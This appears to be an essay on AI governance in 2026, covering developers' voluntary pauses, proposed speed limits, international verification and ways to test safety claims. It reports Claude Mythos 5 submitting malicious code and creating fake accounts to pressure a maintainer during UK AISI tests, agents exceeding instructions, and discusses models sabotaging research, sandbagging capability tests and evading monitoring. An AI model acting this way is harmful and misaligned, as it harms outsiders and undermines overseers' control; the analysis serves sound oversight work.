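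This is consistent with Anthropic's view of competition, and a company that expects its rivals to keep racing has some reason to adopt such a policy. But a promise to pause is most valuable when keeping it requires a sacrifice, and the new policy lapses at that point. The policy also depends on Anthropic's own estimate of its lead. A developer that underestimates its lead, or worries about a rival's secret progress, can conclude that it no longer has time to pause.

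OpenAI's August pause suggests that written commitments can work. OpenAI had set a level of danger in its rules in advance, and it stopped some of its work after early evidence suggested that Astra had reached that level. Anthropic's November delay, however, came after the company had dropped its promise. Developers can evidently slow down without being bound to, but outsiders then cannot predict when they will.

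Critics made the withdrawn promise part of a broader case against the company. In November, shortly before the company's stock market debut, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and they included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November.

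Amodei's essay came out less than two weeks after the statement, and Nolan presents the proposed waiting period as an attempt to address such concerns. The accusation of racing is hard to dismiss, since METR estimates that Anthropic is getting faster, largely with the help of AI. But the statement came before Anthropic disclosed its six-week delay, so some signatories might now judge the company less harshly.

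### People who left

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. On the day of Anthropic's debut, Coxon spoke at a protest outside its offices, where more than 100 people called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, gave a personal estimate of a more than 10 percent risk of extinction within a decade but judged that current models posed little risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter.

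David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October and called its culture "broken". OpenAI responded that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press, the company accused them of mishandling sensitive information, and the researchers accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak was reportedly told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and answered that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

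Outsiders can't settle that dispute from the public statements. A resignation doesn't prove that a company is reckless, since employees who think it is careful have no reason to make news. But safety staff are among the few people who can tell a real pause from a fake one. If they believe that talking to evaluators could get them fired, a company's claims of restraint become harder to check, even if the company had good reasons to dismiss these three.

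### Does one careful company pull the others up?

Amodei also makes a larger argument for building carefully at the frontier, which he calls the "race to the top". He argues that a company can improve its rivals by example. It publishes safety methods that they can adopt. Its responsible practices attract talented people, so competitors adopt the same practices to keep up in hiring. It also publishes detailed risk analyses, which help the public oversee the whole industry.

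Hiring influences other companies partly because Amodei asks people who join Anthropic for a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few candidates have done so, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect.

Mowshowitz likes this mechanism but worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name whatever practice they think it wants to hear about, which would give other companies a false idea of what matters to recruits. If good practices attract staff, resignations in protest should also push a company to improve. That pressure can apply to Anthropic too, which lost several prominent safety researchers in 2026.

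Safety policies are the best example of copying among developers. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI published a comparable policy, the Preparedness Framework, that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Governments were asking for such policies at the time, so Anthropic's example was probably not the only cause. But if OpenAI did copy the idea, the race to the top helped produce a real pause three years later, although Anthropic had dropped its own promise by then.

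The delays of 2026 fit the theory less well, because OpenAI paused first. Anthropic initially said it had no need to pause, but delayed its own training three months later. OpenAI may have set the example, or both companies may have been responding to the same incidents and pressure from staff. Amodei accepts that a company can get others to improve without being in the lead, though he thinks the leader has more influence.

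This matters because he also concedes that being ahead speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is drawing its rivals into two races, one towards better practice and one towards superintelligence. He considers even Anthropic's best practice badly inadequate for superintelligence, so he thinks the gains from the first race don't justify the second. If a company can also set an example from second place, the race to the top is only a weak reason for it to stay in front.

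One commenter on StanislavKrym's post defends Anthropic by supposing that things have an 80 percent chance of going well if it builds the decisive system and a 60 percent chance if anyone else does. If Anthropic is one of three companies equally likely to build it, taking part raises the overall chance from 60 percent to about 67. But taking part also leaves the field less time for safety research. Gan estimates that a month of this research removes about 8 percent of the hazard. By a rough calculation, the benefit then disappears if Anthropic's presence brings the decisive system forward by more than two or three months. If its example also raises the chance of a good outcome under the other companies to 65 percent, the limit is about four months.

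If these illustrative figures are roughly right, the race to the top has to make rivals much safer to offset even a modest acceleration. Anthropic has competed with OpenAI for years, and their rivalry may well have already brought powerful AI forward by more than four months. Nobody has measured this acceleration or how much safer the rivals have become.

Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes does the right thing when it requires a sacrifice and sometimes does not, and that circumstances sometimes leave it no choice.

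### Weeks, when the models call for months

The table lists the main voluntary delays of 2026.

| Announced | What the company held back | For how long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI: some training of models meant for release | Two weeks, longer for its largest run | The Hugging Face incident and Astra's hacking abilities |
| September | OpenAI: training of its most advanced models | No end date given | Agents exceeding their instructions |
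| September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved, with a successor in November | Failed safety standards |
| November | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | No specific incident |
| November | Anthropic: use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days per model | No specific incident |

Two of the five followed incidents, and one followed a model's failure to meet internal standards. Anthropic's two had no specific trigger, though they came after a summer of break-ins across the industry. Stopping after an incident works only while incidents are small enough to recover from. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 is more encouraging, because the company acted on its own tests before customers had the model.

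All the delays with a known length are short beside what the arguments for slowing down require. Six weeks is about a ninth of the shorter period that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk, and about a ninth of the year of safety research in Gan's main plan. By Gan's equations, if one of three companies stopped for six weeks at the start of the takeoff period, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 74 percent. If all three stopped together, it would fall to about 71 percent. (Anthropic's transfers of staff could make its delay worth more than this, but it also put off only one stage of one model's training.)

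The record is evidence against the strongest claim about competition, that no developer can delay at all. OpenAI slowed down while it was losing money and trailing a rival in revenue, and Anthropic slowed down within two weeks of going public. Neither company has yet accepted a delay long enough to lose its competitive position.

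## Could shared rules slow every developer at once?

A developer that slows down alone falls behind its rivals and, in Gan's race model, achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would. A common rule delays every developer equally, so nobody falls behind by obeying it. But somebody has to write the rule, check that companies follow it, and decide what to do about developers in other countries.

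### The July 2026 letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The signers asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,224 a day later.

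They reasoned that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, after which capability could grow faster than people can understand or control it. They added that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone down together.

The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said they wanted the option of slowing down later but did not want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, signed without knowing whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but he thought it would be negligent not to have a plan for one.

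Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the letter, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, quotes a rough count from that evening, in which about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. Senior researchers signed at a much higher rate.

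The modest request probably helped the letter attract so many signatures, but it also drew criticism. Soares called the letter decent by the standards of 2024 but said it still played down the danger. If engineers disagreed as widely about whether a bridge would collapse, he argued, they would close it immediately. Mowshowitz would also have gone further, but he thinks the vagueness was worth accepting to get the signatures. He thinks governments have to prepare now, whatever they later decide, because they won't have time once the need is obvious.

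The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could make its companies slow down now with almost no preparation, although preparation would make the slowdown cheaper and more effective. If so, the missing tools matter most for an international agreement, in which each government has to check what others are doing inside their borders.

### A waiting period before AI improves AI

Amodei's proposals have become stricter. In 2025 Anthropic supported state laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. In June 2026 Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for an AI equivalent of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. Outside testers would examine every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the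 other three. The government could block a model that failed.

That plan dealt with the release of finished models. In September Amodei proposed three steps to address the pace of development. Each frontier developer would admit outside evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

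In November he set out five principles for a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier (summarised in Parekh, 2026, *AI*). A company would have to assess the risks each time it began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government testers or licensed private testers could block training as well as release. Outside evaluators would have access similar to an employee's. The law would also set capability thresholds, which no company could pass without matching improvements in safety and security.

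The remaining principle is a waiting period before a significantly more capable model is allowed to help improve later ones. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days, much longer than Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), he thinks models could soon build their successors without human help, and he wants to keep that process from "accelerating out of control".

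The delay depends on how much better the new model is at research. While the company waits, its researchers carry on with the old model. If the new one would make their work r times as fast, a wait of W days costs them

W × (1 − 1/r)

days of progress. With a wait of 75 days and a new model that speeds research up by 10 percent, the company loses about 7 days. If the new model makes research three times as fast, the company loses 50. The rule therefore does little while AI contributes little to research, and most when recursive self-improvement is strong.

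An inspector enforcing the wait would need records of which model did which work, and would have to judge whether that work was capability research. Anthropic exempts safety and security work from its own waiting period. A similar exemption in law would tempt companies to label other projects as safety research. A company might also release a series of small upgrades, none "significantly" more capable than the last, or keep a model officially in training while its researchers were already using it. The law would have to define when a model counts as new and when the waiting period starts.

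### Four options from the AI Futures Project

About a week after the letter, the AI Futures Project proposed four ways for the US government to pace American companies.

| Option | Example | What an inspector has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All compute serves outside customers | That no chips train or improve models |
| Minimum shares of compute | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | What the chips are doing, and that the safety results are public |
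| Lag on research models | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago may help with AI research | Which model does each piece of research |
| Cap on risk | 1% existential risk per company per month | The risk itself, as outside assessors estimate it |

The pause is the simplest to check, but the group sees it as a stopgap. A company could generate training data in advance and use it as soon as the pause ended. Its engineers could also keep finding ways to run existing models more cheaply.

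The minimum shares leave 5 percent of compute for capability research. A company could get around the customer share by having a friendly "customer" generate training data and send it back, or by training on records of how people use its products. The group would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data.

Checking the safety share is harder because much research improves both safety and capability. The group would make companies publish the work, so a company that used this compute for capability research would pay the whole bill and share the results with its competitors. But if researchers had to publish all their code, they might avoid experimenting on the company's real systems, which would make the work less relevant to safety. The group suggests starting at about 5 percent, so that little goes wrong if companies misuse all of it, and letting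 auditors approve exceptions before raising the share to 25 percent.

The nine-month lag is essentially Amodei's waiting period, three to four and a half times as long. The public would probably get to use each model before the company used it for research, which would give outsiders time to find faults. The lag would also delay the point at which a misaligned model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals. Inspectors would again have to recognise AI research. The group thinks inspectors could learn to do this, and it would drop the exemptions for safety work if companies abused them.

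For the cap on risk, assessors with employee-level access would estimate the danger from each company over the coming months, and the government would average their estimates. The monthly limit of 1 percent is far looser than the standard in aviation, where the FAA allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A 1 percent risk spread over the roughly 730 hours in a month is about 14,000 times as high, and the event would be much worse. If three companies stayed exactly at the cap for 18 months, the cumulative hazard would be 3 × 0.01 × 18 = 0.54, which gives a 42 percent chance of catastrophe.

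The group still considers the cap the best of the four if governments run it well, because it rewards companies for reducing danger as well as for slowing down. A company that caught a model trying to pass its own goals on to its successor could lower its assessed risk by withdrawing the model or by choosing a slower design whose reasoning people can read. A limit on chips would give the company no reason to do either. But the cap depends on numerical estimates of risk, which hardly anyone produces. METR's assessment of several developers, which the group cites as a precedent, contains none. Companies would also press the assessors for low estimates, and the group admits it is difficult to build an institution that resists such pressure.

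### Fixing the dates or fixing the risk

Under a rule on compute, the date when each level of capability arrives doesn't depend on how well safety research is going, whereas a cap on risk makes a developer wait until the danger is low enough, however long that takes. Gan compares the two in the takeoff scenario, setting each to delay progress by a year if safety research is as productive as estimated. This requires minimum compute shares of about 67 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety, or a risk cap of about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. The table shows what happens if research turns out less productive and the rules stay the same, with the risk from developing at full speed held at 75 percent throughout.

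| Productivity of safety research | Delay under minimum shares | Chance of catastrophe under minimum shares | Delay under the cap | Chance of catastrophe under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated | 12 months | 16% | 12 months | 65% |
| Half as high | 12 months | 40% | 25 months | 82% |
| A quarter as high | 12 months | 60% | 52 months | 95% |

The cap leaves more total risk than the shares in every row, and in the lower two it leaves more than no rule would. It limits the risk in each month but not the number of months, so a developer that can't make its models safer spends years just below the limit. Gan's simulated developer also runs at full speed until it reaches the cap in month 13, so it starts its extra safety work late. If it started with a year of safety research, it could obey the same cap and leave only a 2 percent risk, but the cap gives it no reason to start early.

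The AI Futures Project favours the cap partly because it slows companies late, when AI models can help with alignment, whereas minimum shares of compute slow them mostly early. Gan's model supports this argument if safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff period. A year's delay under a cap then lowers the risk slightly more than minimum shares do. So the cap could be the better rule if late research is especially good, but it fails badly if research is disappointing. While nobody knows which is true, minimum shares look like the safer choice. A limit on total risk over the whole period would fix one of the cap's faults, but assessors would find total risk even harder to estimate.

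### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

A regulator could also start with a strict limit and adjust it. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a company that learns about a technology's dangers both by scaling it up and by waiting for more information. Scaling is irreversible, so it may cause lasting harm, while waiting delays the benefits. The company may care less about harm than society does, and it may know things the regulator doesn't.

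Suppose a system is equally likely to be safe or harmful. At full scale, society gains 10 if it is safe and loses 10 if it is harmful, whereas the company gains 10 or loses only 2. The company expects to gain 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 2 = 4, so it goes ahead at once, though society on average gains nothing. If a year of study would reveal the answer, society could go ahead only with a safe system and expect 0.5 × 10 = 5, minus the cost of a year's delay. A limit that holds the company back until the results arrive secures that gain. (These numbers are invented.)

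If the company privately discovers during the year that the system is harmful, it will choose to stay below the limit, because it would lose 2 by scaling up. The regulator therefore doesn't need to know everything the company knows. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator should set the limit at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology, and update the limit as evidence comes in. This gives society the best guaranteed result whatever the company privately learns, and for a wide range of company motives.

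They also show that, among policies with that guarantee, this is the only one the regulator would always want to carry through. A government might promise to pay a company for future restraint, then prefer to withdraw the payments once the company had acted. Adaptive limits avoid this problem because the limit at each date is the one the regulator would choose on the current evidence.

The result supports thresholds that rise with evidence of safety, rather than a fixed waiting period. But it concerns a single company and a regulator who acts in society's interest and can observe how far the technology has advanced, and it doesn't give the right speed for AI.

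### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI's plan to limit how far AI may exceed people needs a measure of capability, and Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin reports that OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the measure a week earlier and published the company's scores.

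A language model reads a text in small pieces, usually words or parts of words, and gives each possible next piece a probability. If p1, p2 and so on are the probabilities it gave to the N pieces that actually came next, then

perplexity = (p1 × p2 × … × pN)^(−1/N)

Suppose a model predicts three words in turn and gives the words that actually appear probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. This is the same average uncertainty as choosing among four equally likely words. A better model that gave the same words probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4 would have a perplexity of about 2.5, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. A limit on capability would therefore set a minimum perplexity for all models.

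Inspectors could calculate the measure quickly, using private texts that no developer had seen. It also changes smoothly, so they could see a model approaching the limit.

But perplexity doesn't measure some of what makes a model capable. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text. If the law limited only perplexity, companies would have a reason to put more compute into that kind of training, which can also teach models to please a grader instead of helping people. A company could also deliberately make a model's predictions look worse without weakening its other skills. The AI Futures Project expects similar cheating on any capability test. It suggests that inspectors train the model further to see whether hidden ability appears, and have AI auditors search the company's research records.

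Developers also cut text into pieces of different sizes. Suppose two models give a passage the same probability, but one reads it as 50 pieces and the other as 100. If the first has a perplexity of 16, the second has a perplexity of 4, even though they predict equally well. Inspectors can correct for this by averaging over characters instead of pieces. But OpenAI's limits are supposed to govern how models compare with people, and it is harder to turn perplexity into that comparison. A broader measure would help, and the AI Futures Project suggests combining many tests, some of them private, into one index.

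### What governments have done so far

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September 2026, provides for outside audits of AI companies. Amodei welcomes it as support for the kind of evaluators Anthropic has let in. But the accord doesn't limit how fast companies can develop AI and sets no penalties, so a company that ignored it would risk little more than its reputation.

The government has slowed some releases without a general rule. Nolan reports that Anthropic had to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks in 2026 because of export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Because officials acted under few published rules, American companies can't easily predict the next delay or prepare for it.

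Companies that agree among themselves to slow down could break American competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they supply. A court might treat a pact to postpone new models as such an agreement. Amodei calls some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and says they will need government support. Geoff Penington of OpenAI also mentioned antitrust problems when he signed the July letter. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected to the letter that the signers' companies "could just stop". Each company could stop on its own, but the legal risk comes from deciding to stop together. Congress could remove that risk by ordering the delay itself or by exempting safety agreements from the law.

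Trump has rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, and his administration has argued that international rules would hold America back. According to Parekh, Washington dismissed the September push for pacing as a hoax. Yet in the same month the White House set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline doesn't restrict what either country builds, but it could help one government warn the other about an escaped AI system, or ask about a suspicious data centre before assuming the worst.

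### How long could a pause with China last?

Under Plan A, the AI Futures Project's more ambitious proposal, the United States and China would reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. Both countries would declare their chips, and inspectors would count them and audit data centres. Developers could train models only in places the inspectors had checked.

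Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how long such a pause could hold if each country could cheat in secret. In the model, the follower starts six months behind the leader. If it cheated from the start of the pause, it would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen position, which gives the leader up to a year to discover the cheating and respond. But chips keep accumulating during the pause, so catching up takes less time the later the cheating begins. After two years, the follower would need less than six months.

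A shorter warning time requires closer monitoring. Suppose inspectors have a 10 percent chance each month of discovering a secret project. They have a 72 percent chance of finding it over 12 months, but only a 47 percent chance over six months. To have a 72 percent chance in six months, they would need a 19 percent chance each month, or roughly twice the effort. At some point the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the two countries, and the agreement collapses. In Gan's main example, this happens after 18.9 months.

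| Change to the agreement | How long cooperation can last |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't start |

Plan A's five-year pause is much longer than any of these. The figures rest on assumed costs and benefits. Gan also leaves out the risk that inspections would expose military secrets, which could shorten the agreement further. The figures are still a reason to develop cheap verification before anyone needs it, as requested in the July letter. They also suggest that an agreement should limit the growth of compute, because that growth shortens the warning time.

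An international agreement would be harder to police than an American law. Whistleblowers and resident auditors might be enough to catch violations inside American companies, but a government could hide whole data centres from foreign inspectors. The AI Futures Project wants engineers to develop hardware checks, such as devices that monitor the traffic between chips, and wants governments to keep track of chips now so that few can be hidden later. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that publishing verification methods could also help people evade them.

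### Who would gain from the rules?

Critics of the July letter suspected that the leading companies wanted rules to keep newcomers out. Amodei's principles partly address this concern by applying only near the frontier, where the companies they would restrict are mostly the ones asking for the law. The details could still favour established companies, because a start-up that trains its first large model before it has customers can't use 70 percent of its compute to serve them. If regulators exempted start-ups, an established company might fund one to do research it couldn't do itself. Regulators could limit this by counting a start-up's compute together with its backer's.

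The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down. The AI Futures Project answers that the United States could speed up again if China came close to catching up, and that China would progress more slowly with less American work to copy. It thinks domestic rules could provide at most about a year of extra time, while an international agreement could provide many years. Amodei would also tighten controls on chip exports.

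Gan's work on agreements supports this answer for some rules but not for others. If the follower keeps racing, a monthly cap or a lag on research models lowers the danger from the leading country but raises the danger for the world. Both rules slow the leader late in the takeoff period, so the follower can catch up when models are most dangerous. Minimum shares of compute spread the delay more evenly. A government that expects China to race should therefore be wary of the cap, even though it may be the best rule under an international agreement.

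Other opponents fear that rules would give governments too much power over AI, or lead to what some call international tyranny. An official who can block a model could use that power to punish a company for its politics. Amodei's June proposal limits the power to the four listed dangers and calls for protections against favouritism. According to Mowshowitz, he also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. State rules and liability would preserve some safeguards if the federal government weakened its own, but they wouldn't stop it from targeting a company.

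Choosing a rule that is hard to abuse offers more protection. Minimum shares of compute apply equally to every frontier company, and if an inspector took a bribe to overlook a violation, the records could expose it. But it is hard to prove that an estimate of existential risk was biased. The AI Futures Project concedes that its preferred cap is the option most open to abuse, and suggests that governments start with the simpler rules and move to the cap as they become able to run it.

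## How can a claim to be building AI wisely be tested?

Each of the four claims in a responsible-timing argument implies something that people could observe before any catastrophe, so the claims can be tested even though nobody can compare how the same world would turn out with careful developers and with hasty ones. Each claim could turn out to be wrong on its own.

| Claim | What should happen if it is true | How to check | What would count against it | Evidence by December 2026 |
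|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger depends on how people build AI | Equally capable models behave better when their developers take more care | Rate each developer's care first, then run the same tests on every model | Careful and careless developers' models do equally badly | Newer models behaved better in one set of tests, but perhaps not because of better training |
| Developers can turn extra time into safety | The longer researchers study a model, the more of its faults they find and fix | Plant faults in one model and count how many auditors find over time | Auditors soon stop improving, or their methods fail on the next model | AI agents made fast progress on one alignment problem, but models are getting harder to monitor |
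| A less careful rival won't take the lead meanwhile | The leader is still ahead after the delay | Compare rivals' best models before and after | A less careful rival overtakes | OpenAI stayed near the front after delays of several weeks, and nobody has tried a year |
| Developers will use the time well, and stop if the evidence tells them to | Safety work finishes before development resumes, and bad results lengthen the delay | Compare what the developer does with conditions it wrote down first | Development resumes with a condition unmet | OpenAI shelved a model that failed its tests, but Anthropic dropped a promise to pause |

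To test the first claim, researchers have to rate a developer's care before they test its models. Otherwise, when a model misbehaves, anyone can say that its developer wasn't careful enough, and no result could count against the claim.

In July 2026, while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, the model attacked people who had nothing to do with the test. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). Both AISI and Anthropic found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Someone who had previously rated Anthropic the most careful developer would have to count this against the claim or admit that the rating was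 wrong.

Researchers could test the second claim without anyone slowing down. One team would secretly train 20 faults into a copy of a current model, such as a habit of sabotaging certain kinds of code, and teams of auditors would look for them. If the auditors found 3 after a month and 15 after a year, the extra time would have helped. If the total rose only from 3 to 4, the case for waiting would look much weaker. The auditors would have to use only today's AI helpers, since a pause would stop the helpers from improving too. Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones, so a large increase would be weaker evidence for waiting than a small increase would be against it.

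### Choosing the stopping point first

Bostrom's 2026 paper includes a model that shows when a safety test is useful. In the model, a developer has a finished system but doesn't know how dangerous it is. The chance that launching it causes a catastrophe could be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. The developer considers all seven equally likely, so the expected risk is 50 percent. A system with risk r fails a test with probability r and otherwise passes.

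A pass makes the safer possibilities more likely. By Bayes' rule, the expected risk after one pass is

Σ r(1 − r) / Σ (1 − r) = 0.685 / 3.5, or about 20 percent

where each sum runs over the seven possible risks. A second pass lowers it to 12 percent and a third to 9. A failure on the first test raises it to 80 percent. (These figures leave out the safety work that Bostrom's developer does between tests.)

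Suppose the developer launches after one pass and keeps working after a failure. Half of all systems pass the first test, and those launches carry an average risk of 20 percent. Another developer runs the same test but launches regardless of the result, so its average risk is still 50 percent. The test did not improve its decision to launch, though its researchers may have learned what to fix.

In this model, the best plan therefore bases the launch date on the test results. Bostrom adds that the value of testing depends crucially on whether decision-makers are willing and able to act on what they learn.

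One test of a developer's conduct is whether it says in advance what result would make it stop. Once a bad result arrives, a company under pressure can nearly always find a reason to discount it, such as an unrealistic test or a close rival. The result also has to be one that might really happen. For example, a promise to stop if the model tries to seize a nuclear arsenal commits the developer to very little. Outsiders could ask the developer to publish how likely it thought the stopping result was, which would expose a threshold it never expected to reach.

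### Testing a six-week delay

Anthropic put off pretraining from November to January to improve its next model's alignment and security. A delay like this could be tested with a short plan that the company writes on the first day and gives to outside evaluators. (The details below are an illustration and not Anthropic's own plan.) The plan would contain:

- the safety work that the company will finish in six weeks and could not have finished by November
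- the tests it will use, including some that it has not seen, and how many times the evaluators will run them
- the results it needs before pretraining starts
- how long it will extend the delay if it misses them, and who decides

To find out what the six weeks achieved, the company can train two small models with the same data and compute, one using the methods it had ready in November and the other using the methods it has in January. Comparing its next model with its last one would not show this, because the two would differ in size, data and much else. If the small January model behaves better on the evaluators' tests than the November one, the new methods probably help, though they might not work as well on the full-sized model.

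Only improvements that had to come before pretraining count as benefits of the delay. Companies do much of their alignment work in later stages of training, after pretraining ends. If all the new methods belong to those stages, researchers could have developed them while pretraining ran, without the delay.

Evaluators also need enough runs to detect a change in misbehaviour. In AISI's July tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, or 21 percent, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If six weeks of work halved that rate, evaluators would need about 190 runs of each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop at the usual standard of statistical significance. Gan's estimate of the safety yield implies a smaller gain, since six weeks of research at the usual level would remove about 11 percent of the hazard.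 If misbehaviour fell by the same proportion, from 21 percent to about 19, detecting the drop would take about 4,500 runs of each model. With only 43 runs, evaluators could easily misjudge whether a delay had reduced misbehaviour.

To test its security work, the company could hire one team in November to steal a decoy file guarded the same way as the weights, then hire a second team in January with the same budget and time. If the second team got the file just as easily, the security work probably failed.

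The delay could therefore fail in two observable ways. First, the two small models might behave alike in a test large enough to detect a difference, and the second team might steal the file. The delay would then have produced no measurable safety benefit. Second, the results might miss the targets and Anthropic might start pretraining anyway. That would count against the claim that developers act on evidence, even if the delay had made the model somewhat safer. With a plan like this, outsiders could judge whether Anthropic ought to extend the delay in January.

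After the July incident, AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and named three changes it would make before resuming: tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring of tests, and a review of how it designs them. It had made all three by 1 October and was able to resume most of its testing, as it reports in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). This is a useful precedent because anyone can compare what AISI promised with what it did. The conditions would have been stronger if AISI had also specified a result, such as how often an agent trying to escape should fail.

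### Scoring Amodei's forecasts

Amodei's September 2026 essay contains two forecasts that readers can check later. One is his worry that within 6 to 12 months, or between March and September 2027, a misaligned swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the whole internet with a botnet.

The forecast is about what such a swarm could do, so evaluators would have to test that capability. The absence of an attack in September 2027 would not refute the forecast. Evaluators could put the strongest available agents, without safeguards, in a sealed copy of a large, well-defended network and see whether the agents could seize most of the machines and hold them while defenders fought back. If the agents clearly failed in September 2027, and developers had not slowed down much by then, the forecast was wrong. If developers had slowed down much, the deadline should be extended, because Amodei based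 it on AI's accelerating progress.

He also gave no probability, and "could" fits almost any. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose Amodei meant 50 percent and a sceptic says 5 percent. Amodei scores 0.25 whether or not evaluators find the capability in time. The sceptic scores about 0.90 if they find it and 0.0025 if they don't. Only a series of such forecasts could show who has better judgement.

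Forecasters also have to agree on what they are measuring. Mowshowitz recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR then estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. That would make AI's contribution a factor of about 1.8, far above Greenblatt's forecast. But when METR included models from all developers, it got an overall factor of only 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). If AI caused the same share of that acceleration, its contribution was a factor of about 1.3, and Greenblatt was nearly right.

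Amodei's second forecast is that an extra year or two, if researchers used it to advance alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. Nobody can score this forecast unless developers slow down. If a slowdown had begun when he wrote, the earliest fair dates to score it would be September 2027 for one extra year and September 2028 for two. "Greatly" also needs a number. Amodei could predict, for instance, that independent assessors would at least halve their estimate of the risk from a model of a given ability.

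Amodei's forecast could be checked before the full year is up. At Gan's estimated yield, six months of research would remove about 40 percent of the later hazard. If auditors were no better at finding planted faults after those six months, Amodei would have reason to lower his expectations. If nobody slows down, the forecast stays untested, and neither a disaster nor a good outcome would show whether he was right.

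### Written arguments and fixed thresholds

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers write them for nuclear plants and railways. AI companies' risk reports serve a similar purpose, and outsiders can examine their arguments step by step.

METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research. The report concluded that the models then in use posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research. METR agreed with that conclusion but found that the report's evidence did not establish it. Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". It had also argued mainly that AI could not fully automate research, without considering that a large speed-up short of full automation might also be dangerous. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but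 later tests of the model persuaded METR to accept it.

A company can therefore reach the right answer by a bad argument. That did no harm in this case, but the same reasoning might lead a company to approve a dangerous model next time. Writing the argument down was useful because it let METR find the mistakes. The main weakness of a written argument is that the company chooses which evidence to include.

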